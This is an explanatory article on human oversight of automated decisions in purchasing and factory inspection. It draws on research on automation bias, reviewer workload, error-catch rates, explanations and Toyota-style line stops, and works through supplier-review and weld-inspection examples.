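*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks knowledge and power into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see where oversight fails. To monitor a system successfully, overseers must have access to the relevant signs, notice them, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

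In the buyer's case, monitoring fails at the first step because the correct delivery dates are in the warehouse's system, which she does not have open. A brighter warning on her screen or a course on staying alert would not show her those dates.

### Six conditions a manager can check

A purchasing or factory manager cannot easily measure someone's intentions, but the tests can be reduced to six conditions that are fairly simple to check.

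| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Reject a recommendation and see a week later whether the rejection still stands |
| Information beyond the system's own output | Ask the reviewer to open the records behind a score, and note what the software did not use |
| Enough time | Time several careful reviews and multiply by the number of cases |
| Competence | Give the reviewer past cases with known errors |
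| Freedom from penalty for disagreeing | Compare the work, and the consequences, of agreeing and disagreeing |
| A record | Pick a case the reviewer confirmed last month and try to establish why |

Sterz and colleagues do not treat time or competence as separate conditions. In their account, time pressure undermines a reviewer's knowledge and sometimes her power, and competence makes her more likely to have enough knowledge and use her power well. This makes sense in theory, but a manager should still list time and competence separately. Someone other than the reviewer usually sets the workload and pays for the training, so too little time and too little competence are the faults a manager can correct directly.

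A reviewer can stop a wrong block without writing anything down, but other people need a written record to tell a careful confirmation from a careless one. The documentation template that Gaube and colleagues propose therefore includes the reasons for each decision.

But keeping a record can conflict with letting reviewers override a system without penalty. Sterz and colleagues point out that if an override requires a report, reviewers may leave a wrong output in place because they fear they cannot justify changing it. The simplest remedy is to ask for a reason of the same length whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the output.

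### Testing and repairing the supplier review

The buyer can change the outcome. When she clicks "keep", orders to the supplier continue, and the software cannot raise the case again until the next monthly scoring.

She does not have enough information. Her screen shows the score and the software's reasons for it, and both depend on the wrong dates.

She does not have enough time either. Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes, enough to open the delivery records, phone the warehouse and think about the answer. Reviewing 240 suppliers would then take 60 hours, or seven and a half shifts. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review bans on Gmail accounts also have many cases on a tight schedule.

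She does fairly well on competence. She knows the parts and most of the suppliers, but nobody has shown her how the software typically goes wrong. The EDPS recommends including real failures in training because research has found that seeing them can reduce automation bias.

The reviewer has to do more work to disagree with the system than to agree with it. She can confirm a block with one click, but to keep a supplier she must spend ten minutes writing a half-page report. If she rejected one in ten of the 240 recommendations, the 24 reports would take four hours of an eight-hour day, leaving one minute to look at each supplier. Keeping a supplier is also riskier for her in the long term. If it goes bankrupt, her name is on the report, whereas if she blocks a good supplier, nobody is likely to trace the mistake to her.

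The record is therefore incomplete as well. For each confirmed block, the company has her name and the time of the click, but no reason for the decision.

The most important fix is to cut the number of cases the reviewer must decide that day, which the carmaker can do without hiring anyone. Suppose it has open orders with only 24 of the 240 suppliers the software blocked. The reviewer could check those carefully in six hours, leaving two hours for breaks and notes. The other 216 blocks don't immediately affect orders, so the software can mark those accounts, and a buyer can review each one when somebody next wants to use that supplier.

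The buyer needs more information as well as fewer cases, because she would learn nothing new from looking at the same score for 15 minutes. The carmaker should also show her the warehouse's delivery record beside the score and replace the half-page report with a one-line reason for either choice. With these changes, she would probably see that the seat frames arrived in the slots the warehouse had assigned, and keep the supplier.

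The marks on the other 216 accounts could lead colleagues to leave those suppliers out when they invite bids. Nobody would then ask for the review, and the mark would have become the decision. This would be the same problem as in the SCHUFA case, but inside a single company. One solution is to hide the mark until a buyer has drawn up the list of bidders.

A second reviewer, by contrast, would help very little. The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks critical decisions. This can catch one person's lapses or prejudices, but two buyers who each have two minutes and the same wrong dates will probably both block the seat-frame supplier.

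### Can a review requirement make a bad system look safe?

Green thinks poor working conditions are only part of the problem. He examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. On his reading of the research, people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He says the policies also do harm by creating a "false sense of security". They allow an agency to use a faulty or controversial algorithm as long as a person has the final say, so officials feel less need to ask whether they should use it at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

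Most of Green's examples come from courts, police forces and welfare agencies, but he notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government. At the carmaker, a pilot might show that one recommended block in 20 is wrong, and the purchasing director might buy the software anyway because a buyer will check every case. When the seat-frame supplier complains, the director could then point out that the buyer clicked "confirm".

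The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure and so protect the system's reputation. The causal power, knowledge and self-control that Sterz and colleagues propose as conditions for oversight also make someone morally responsible, so a buyer who could not have known about the warehouse's mistake is not responsible for missing it and should not be blamed.

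People who have no real choice seem to feel less responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt they had contributed less to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This does not prove that they were less responsible, but it suggests that a company that relies on a reviewer's conscience should first give her a real choice.

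One reply to Green is that the evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did catch a system's mistakes, and they warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has defined what effective oversight is. This is a fair point, but it only partly answers Green, who does not want to leave decisions to the software alone and would accept human review where tests show that it works. He opposes using a review requirement as a substitute for those tests.

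He proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, with evidence that the planned human review is effective and that the software improves people's decisions. It may use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to examine the justification and a democratic body has approved it.

For the first stage, the carmaker could run a simple trial. It could take 200 past cases with known outcomes, have some buyers decide them with the software and others without it, and compare their mistakes. If the buyers with the software do no better, the company has no good reason to use it, even if many people sign off the results.

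Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, also wants institutions to do more of the overseeing. He argues they should be designed on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. His six principles include a written justification for each system, fixed terms or rotation for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and the right to challenge an organisation in court. Organisations should also disclose whether human review is real or only symbolic.

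The strongest reason to involve the institution is that some errors are hard to see in a single case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. At the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs. At the systemic layer, people review results over days or weeks and change the system or the work processes around it. At the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties.

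Suppose the warehouse's new slots made nine suppliers look late. A buyer would have to discover the same mistake nine times, and even then the wrong dates could produce the same nine recommendations next month. An analyst who sorted the month's blocks by warehouse could spot the cluster in minutes and have someone correct the dates once.

More layers do not guarantee better oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that splitting responsibility between two official overseers would lead neither to act. They also tried the template in three other settings, none of them a factory or purchasing department. They report that it helped people think through the arrangements, but not that it reduced errors. The EDPS adds that Laux's approach may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. Committees are also too slow to handle emergency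 stops.

Green's second stage is the hardest to copy in a company, because the public does not vote on a carmaker's purchasing software. A works council could speak for employees if the software scored them, but it does not represent suppliers. If the purchasing director approves the system alone, the person who expects savings from it also judges its risks. The plant's logistics managers would be a better check, since a wrongly blocked supplier could leave them without parts.

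The carmaker could also ask the suppliers. The EDPS recommends giving people affected by a decision a clear way to appeal and to report errors. If the carmaker gave each supplier ten days' notice of a block and the reason for it, the seat-frame supplier could send its delivery receipts and the warehouse's messages about the new slots. The supplier has the missing information and a strong reason to provide it. If the carmaker suspects fraud, notice would give a dishonest supplier time to destroy evidence, so the carmaker could instead pause new orders at once and hear the supplier's side before making the block permanent.

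## How well do people catch automated errors?

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will miss some errors and sometimes overturn a correct decision. A company gains from review only if the errors its reviewers catch would have cost more than the errors they introduce. The share of errors caught varies with how rare the errors are, how visible they are, and what else the reviewer has to do.

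### Why watching a reliable system is hard

Psychologists described the problem long before companies used AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including spotting and fixing unexpected faults.

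According to Bainbridge, experiments show that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little changes on it. A planner who has looked at routine steel orders all afternoon is therefore unlikely to be looking closely when a wrong one appears. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in, and making them click "confirm" probably doesn't solve it either.

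Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the routine monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. If the rule that blocks steel orders with missing data stops working, the planner sees no warnings, just as when every order is complete. Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. A welding controller might raise the current to make up for worn electrodes, so the welds stay sound until the controller reaches its limit. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

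Operators also lose skills they do not use. Someone who once ran a plant by hand becomes slow and clumsy after years of monitoring, yet has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the job. The same could happen in purchasing. A buyer who has negotiated steel contracts for ten years may sense that 375 tonnes is wrong, but someone hired only to approve orders may not. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely get to practise on the job.

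Automation bias can lead a person to accept wrong advice from a system, or to miss a problem because the system gave no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link the second mistake to complacency, and study both when a system first fails after a run of correct results.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A buyer who approves orders while answering suppliers' calls will give most of her attention to the calls, but if she does nothing except watch orders, she will soon stop paying attention to them. Short periods of review with no other duties, separated by different work, are probably the best compromise.

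### What experiments with overseers have found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play job or loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version left out both inputs.

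In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, one saw the fair system's grades, and one saw the generic system's grades. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without either system, they favoured women. The fair system removed that bias, but the discriminatory system turned it into a bias against women and made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

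Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. When the software rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. The professionals' choices still reflected the software's bias, even though they ignored much of its advice.

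The experiment is better evidence of people's willingness to resist a system than of their ability to spot its errors. Participants didn't have to discover the fault, because the researchers told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. The generic system was also more accurate, at about 91 per cent of hiring cases against 85 per cent for the fair one, and participants had money at stake. A personnel manager with hiring targets might face a similar temptation. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

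Experience alone may not help people catch errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked. But the researchers also report that child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and that many people spot factual mistakes made by chatbots. In both examples, people could probably compare the output with something they already knew.

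Some overseers respond to doubt by checking everything, which can cancel the benefit of automation. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Bainbridge describes a 1980 experiment in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

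Reviewers can also lose motivation over several months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week for three months. They disliked the repetition and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that it had any effect. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. A buyer who cannot see whether corrections affect next month's scoring has the same reason to lose interest.

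In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many earlier experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were the better judges and worsen them when the AI was. The experiments predate today's systems, so the averages may no longer hold.

Gaube and colleagues have since distinguished three goals of oversight, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together outperform either alone. The 2024 result concerns synergy, the hardest goal. An inspector can still be useful by taking over when a camera breaks down, even if she never improves on the camera's results while it works.

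### When does review do more good than harm?

A company can estimate whether review is worthwhile from a few numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Averaged over all decisions, review pays if:

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate × cost of a false override + cost of reviewing one decision

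The left side of the condition is what review saves and the right side is what it costs, assuming that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that software makes 10,000 purchasing decisions and gets 200 (2 per cent) wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 100. They also wrongly override 2 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 196 errors. After review, the company has 296 wrong decisions instead of 200.

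Review can still save money, because an uncorrected error may cost more than a false override. If an uncorrected error costs €500 and a false override costs €100, review prevents losses of €50,000 and causes losses of €19,600, a net saving of €30,400 before reviewers' pay. Excluding that pay, review breaks even when an uncorrected error costs 1.96 times as much as a false override.

The saving is €3.04 per decision, which pays for about four and a half minutes of review if a reviewer costs €40 an hour. Shorter reviews would save wages but would probably lower the catch rate.

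Exception handling can improve the result. Suppose the software picks out the 1,000 riskiest decisions, which contain 120 of the 200 errors. In this case, reviewers look only at those decisions, and their catch and false-override rates stay the same.

| | No review | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors left | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 0 | 196 | about 18 |
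| Wrong decisions in total | 200 | 296 | about 158 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | €100,000 | €69,600 | about €71,800 |
| Cost of review at two minutes each | €0 | about €13,300 | about €1,300 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth of decisions costs the company about €73,100 in total, compared with about €82,900 for reviewing all of them. But 80 errors are in the 9,000 decisions nobody reviews, and these figures hold only if the software can tell which decisions are risky.

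Review becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the 10,000 decisions contain only 20 errors. Reviewers with the same skills would catch 10 of them and wrongly override about 200 correct decisions. Even if the reviewers worked for nothing, review would save money only if an uncorrected error cost at least about 20 times as much as a false override. In practice the catch rate would probably fall as well, because people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

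Wrongly overriding the software can cost more than accepting a wrong block. If software blocks a supplier that is about to go bankrupt and a buyer keeps it anyway, an assembly line could stop, while wrongly blocking a sound supplier might only mean paying slightly more elsewhere. Which error costs more also depends on whether the company counts losses to others, such as a suspended driver's lost income.

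### Why a supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer can fail to learn from experience when to trust the software, even if the reviewer has no prejudice against machines.

In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a machine recommends whether to act on each case, and a supervisor with their own view of the case decides. The supervisor does not know whether the machine's judgement is better or worse than their own, and updates their estimate of it when they see whether the machine was right. They see this only if they act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, does not learn whether the patient had the disease. The researchers call this verification bias.

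Weld inspection works the same way. An inspector who tests a weld with ultrasound learns whether it is bad, but paint and trim soon cover any weld she lets through untested. Suppose 10 of 10,000 welds are bad, and the software flags all of them along with 50 good ones. An inspector who trusts the software tests only the 60 flagged welds and finds five false alarms for every bad weld. Her trust falls because she sees these errors but never learns that the software was right to pass the other 9,940 welds.

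She then goes back to testing the welds that look bad to her. This time she can compare the software's verdict with every test result, including the cases where it rightly disagreed with her. Her trust recovers, she starts following its flags again, and false alarms increase. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if cases needing action are rare enough, the supervisor of a better machine never reaches a settled view and "never fully ignores but regularly overrules it".

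When such cases are common, there is some chance in the model that the supervisor of a worse machine will permanently believe that it is better. Suppose a third of the welds in a faulty batch are bad and the software finds only half of them. If the inspector tests only flagged welds, she will find that most of them are bad, which seems to confirm that the software works. She will never see the bad welds it missed.

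This is a proof about an idealised supervisor rather than an observation of real ones, and some factories do get late feedback when a weld fails in a durability test. But the model could explain overrides that managers might otherwise put down to stubbornness. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) quotes Gurkan as saying that people need to learn from machines constantly, not selectively. A plant could do this by testing 50 randomly chosen welds every shift, regardless of how the software or the inspector rated them. Nearly all would be good, and the inspector would see how often the software is right to pass a weld.

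### Can people oversee a system that outperforms them?

Human review may seem pointless if software makes better decisions than the people who check it. Bainbridge asked whose decision should stand when a person disagrees with a computer that was installed because human judgement was not good enough. She called checking such a computer an impossible task. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether it would be more rational to give oversight to another digital agent. He would do so for individual operating decisions if machines were clearly better than people in speed, reliability, cost and precision, and would combine people and machines if neither was better on everything.

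The objection is right that reviewers add errors when they replace the judgement of more accurate software with their own. Suppose the software decides 10,000 cases and gets 98 per cent right, while a buyer deciding alone would get 90 per cent right. If she redecides every case, the number of errors rises from 200 to 1,000.

A reviewer can improve on an automated system that is more accurate than she is overall. Whether her review helps depends on how often she catches the system's errors and how often she overrides correct decisions. Her skill matters less here than having information the system lacks. For example, a buyer can improve on the software's decisions if she overrides them only when she has specific evidence unavailable to it, such as the warehouse's own delivery dates.

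People can also judge results without understanding how the software reached them. A production manager may be unable to follow a forecasting model with thousands of inputs, but can count how often the plant ran out of steel. Bainbridge likewise thought people could monitor a computer only at a higher level, by asking whether its decisions were acceptable. Judging by results works less well when they arrive late or not at all. For example, a carmaker that blocks a supplier doesn't see how that supplier would have performed.

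Bainbridge argued that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods the person can follow, at a speed the person can keep up with, even when this is technically less efficient. A company might therefore choose a slightly less accurate forecasting model because a planner can trace its mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more errors the planner then catches.

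A second system could do some of the checking, and probably should for fast decisions. But if it reads the same database, it will probably repeat any mistake caused by wrong data. People still have to decide what counts as an error and notice when the second system fails. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

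The objection therefore holds for one arrangement, where a person with no independent information reviews each output of a system that performs better than they do. A company should not count this review as a safeguard. It would do better to have the person work at a stage where they know something the system does not, or check samples and results.

### How to measure an overseer

Managers often start with the override rate because the software already records it, but the rate does not separate correct overrides from wrong ones. In the illustrative example, reviewers overrode 296 of 10,000 decisions and were right in 100 cases and wrong in 196. Other reviewers could override the same number and be right much more or less often.

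| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 190 | 106 | 2.96% | 116 |
| As in the example | 100 | 196 | 2.96% | 296 |
| Harmful | 0 | 296 | 2.96% | 496 |

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls by half in a year, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its decisions.

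Testers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, such as old cases with known mistakes. To measure false overrides, they also need cases known to be right. If a reviewer approves a planted order, the system must stop it from reaching the mill.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of a person's catch rate. If a buyer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. A purchasing department may need several months to plant 100 errors without changing the work it is trying to measure.

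Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors to test reviewers carries the same risk if reviewers mistake them for real ones. Telling reviewers in advance that they will be tested, and revealing each planted error soon after they decide the case, should reduce the loss of trust. Tests can still overstate the share of errors reviewers normally catch, since reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder. Tests also cover only the kinds of mistake the tester has thought of.

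A second way to measure how well people catch errors is to check how their overrides turned out. For example, if a planner raised an order that the software had cut, the plant's records can show whether it used the extra steel. Field studies of order overrides make this kind of comparison. One bad result proves little, because a sensible override can turn out badly if a customer unexpectedly cancels, but a year of results should show whether a planner's changes help.

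The outcomes of overrides alone cannot show which errors the reviewer missed. They can also be one-sided, as de Véricourt and Gurkan describe. If a buyer keeps a supplier that the software advised blocking, the carmaker soon learns whether it delivers, but if she confirms the block, nobody learns whether it would have delivered. The carmaker could have an experienced colleague investigate a random sample of confirmed blocks in depth, without seeing the software's score or the buyer's decision.

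Reviewers should also see the results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on their performance or the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. For the buyer, a monthly list of the errors she caught or missed and the good decisions she overturned would be more useful than another reminder to stay alert.

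## How is oversight carried out in inspection and machine control?

In factory inspection, people mostly check the parts that software rejects, although passing a defective part is the more dangerous mistake. In machine control, people often cannot check individual decisions because a robot moves before anyone can react.

### One bracket at the camera station

Suppose the seat-frame supplier welds 10,000 steel brackets onto its frames each week. A camera photographs every weld, and software compares the image with the good and bad welds in its training data. It then gives the weld a score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly good).

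An engineer has to decide what happens at each score. At 90 or above, the frame might go straight to the paint shop, and below 40 a machine might take it off the line. Welds with scores in between go to an inspector. Narrowing this middle range saves her time but leaves more decisions to the software. In this example, the supplier sends her every weld that scores below 90, because scrapping a good frame costs more than half a minute of her time.

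Of the 10,000 brackets, 50 have bad welds. The software catches 49 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones.

| | Software passes | Software flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good brackets | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |
| Defective brackets | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 9,752 | 248 | 10,000 |

The software flags 248 brackets for the inspector, and about four in five of them are good. It classifies 98 per cent of good brackets and 98 per cent of bad ones correctly, but there are 199 good brackets for every bad one among all the brackets it checks, so false alarms outnumber the real defects it catches.

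Even if the reviewer correctly judges all 248 brackets the machine rejected, one bad bracket still leaves the plant because the machine passed it and she never sees it. Reviewing rejects does not oversee passes, however careful the reviewer is. Her mistakes can also release more bad brackets. If she mistakes five of the 49 bad welds for false alarms, six bad brackets leave the plant instead of one.

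The engineer could raise the threshold to 95, which might flag the last bad bracket too. But if the software then flags 5 per cent of the good brackets, the inspector has 548 brackets to check each week. At 30 seconds each, her checking time rises from about two hours to more than four and a half.

### Checking the parts that pass

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that moves a camera over cooker hoods at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. The software marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. The software was about 85 per cent accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit button icons for damage.

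Ünal and colleagues considered this good enough for a pilot because the operator looks at every flagged region. This catches false alarms but not defects the software misses, and they give no separate figure for missed defects. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the hood 82 per cent less often than before. The researchers, who work for a company that took part in the project, interpret this as less eye strain, and operators did report significantly lower mental demand. But it also means people look less at the surfaces the software has passed.

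A plant can test a random sample of passed parts. If the seat-frame supplier tests 50 passed brackets a day with ultrasound, or 250 a week, the week's sample has a less than 3 per cent chance of including the one missed defect. Sampling at this rate is useful for noticing that the software has got worse, but it is unlikely to catch an individual miss.

Even then, sampling can be slow to reveal a fault. Suppose dust settles on the camera lens and the software starts missing 20 of the 50 bad welds each week. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the missed welds is about 40 per cent in the first week and 87 per cent within four weeks. By the end of the fourth week, 80 bad brackets have passed the camera check.

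The supplier would find the fault sooner if it ran 20 brackets with known bad welds past the camera every morning. The software should flag 19 or 20 of them with a clean lens and about 12 with a dusty one. These test pieces only cover kinds of defect that somebody has already collected, so the plant still needs the random sample to catch new ones.

Counting the flags would not help much here, because the dusty lens only lowers the weekly total from 248 to 229, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

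Even with a clean lens, software can lose accuracy because the parts or conditions no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this drift. A new steel coating or a different lamp above the line could cause it. Moving software to another factory raises the same problem. When Audi prepared to take its weld inspection to other Volkswagen Group plants, its team first identified the differences in weld settings there to retrain the model.

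### Trial runs and the way back to manual inspection

Before relying on the software, a plant can have it score every weld while inspectors still decide what happens to each one. When the software and an inspector disagree, someone cuts the weld open or tests it another way, because the inspector may be wrong. The plant should also test some welds that both passed, since both can miss the same defect.

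A short trial can make the software look better than it is. If it misses one bad weld in 20 on average, it still has about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least 49 of 50 bad welds in a single week. Over four weeks, with 200 bad welds, its chance of catching at least 196 is about 3 per cent.

The plant then needs a rule for when to stop using the software. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies recommend testing a system away from production first, setting thresholds at which the operator goes back to a system without AI, and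 having a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual work.

However, manually inspecting 10,000 brackets a week at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, which is more than two full-time inspectors can work. A supplier that has kept only one inspector can't go back to manual inspection unless it slows the line or stores unchecked frames. Silverline reduced the operators at its final inspection station from three to one, so it would probably have to find two more if the camera failed. The operators would also need manual inspection skills, which CISA and ASD's ACSC warn can fade when staff rely heavily on AI.

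### Do explanations help inspectors?

An inspector who sees only a score has to guess what the software flagged. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested whether showing inspectors this information would help. In the summer of 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. They had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board.

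All the workers saw a quality score for each board. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong, but not how accurate it was. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which highlights the part of the image that looks abnormal. Of the 56 workers, six ran out of time and two approved every board. The results cover the other 48, who had almost 14 years' experience on average.

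| | Software alone | Workers with the score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct results followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong results overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects. Workers took about five seconds per board both with and without heatmaps.

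The heatmaps seem to have helped mainly by making workers less likely to overrule correct results. Judging by the accuracy figures, the software was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards as defective. On the other 195, the average worker wrongly overruled it about 13 times with only the score and about three times with a heatmap. On the five wrong results, the average worker made only about half a mistake fewer with a heatmap.

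Workers who saw only the score also approved about five defective boards each. The software had missed two, so on average they must have approved at least three, or roughly one in nine, of the defective boards it had correctly flagged. An inspector who approved the same share of the 49 flagged brackets would let about six bad welds through.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about catching defects that the software misses. Every worker saw every board, including the two defective ones with good scores, whereas the inspector at the camera station never sees the parts that the software passes. One board in seven was defective, compared with one bracket in 200, which probably kept the workers more alert. At least one of the researchers has since joined EthonAI, a company that sells AI software to manufacturers. But both groups worked under the same conditions, so the comparison between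 them is still good evidence for this kind of task.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, because the radiologists raised fewer false alarms while finding the same share of lesions. When the software was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it slightly less often (50.8 per cent of cases) than those without (57.7 per cent).

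Later studies outside factories also found that extra information can make people trust a wrong result. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated sentences relied too much on the AI's verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its level of confidence. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. The difference may arise because a heatmap shows a worker where to look, and on a circuit board she can see whether a component is missing. A written reason, like the "three late deliveries" on the buyer's screen, may give the reader nothing to check.

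The uncertain band may be the worst place to show the software's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right, but did not help meaningfully when it was wrong. People did not show this pattern when they answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A plant could therefore have the inspector judge an uncertain weld before seeing the software's score. This takes a little longer, but only for welds in the uncertain band.

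Reference material may also help inspectors. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for visual faults in video games found more with an AI's help, but became less accurate when the AI described an image wrongly or missed a fault. Detailed background knowledge offset some of this loss of accuracy. For a weld inspector, the equivalent might be photographs of real defects beside the screen.

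### Stopping the line

Long before AI inspection, Toyota's factories let machines and people interrupt production, a practice called jidoka. According to Toyota's virtual factory tour, a machine stops by itself when something abnormal happens, so nobody has to watch it all the time. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* applies the same idea to people, who can stop production when they notice anything suspicious.

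Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's own description of the process. A worker pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard and calls a supervisor. The line stops only when it reaches the next "fixed position", and it need not stop if the supervisor can solve the problem before then.

This delay lets workers raise a doubt with little disruption. On a line that finishes a car every minute, a worker who pulls the rope 20 seconds into a step gives the supervisor 40 seconds to look. If the worker was wrong, the plant has lost almost nothing. Raising a doubt took more effort for the buyer who had to write half a page to keep a supplier. The delay suits quality problems, but a machine must stop immediately if a person is caught in it.

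Toyota UK's *Andon* describes every worker as an expert who may stop the line over a threat to quality. This authority also covers parts that inspection software has passed. A worker bolting a seat into a car may notice that a bracket is loose, even though the camera scored its weld as good. For this to work, managers have to make clear that workers should not fit a part that looks wrong just because the camera passed it. However, workers can only report what they can see or feel, and a weak weld may look sound.

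Automatic stops can miss problems that nobody expected, because a machine stops only for abnormalities it has been set up to detect. A worker who notices such a problem can still pull the rope.

### What Ford, BMW and Audi have installed

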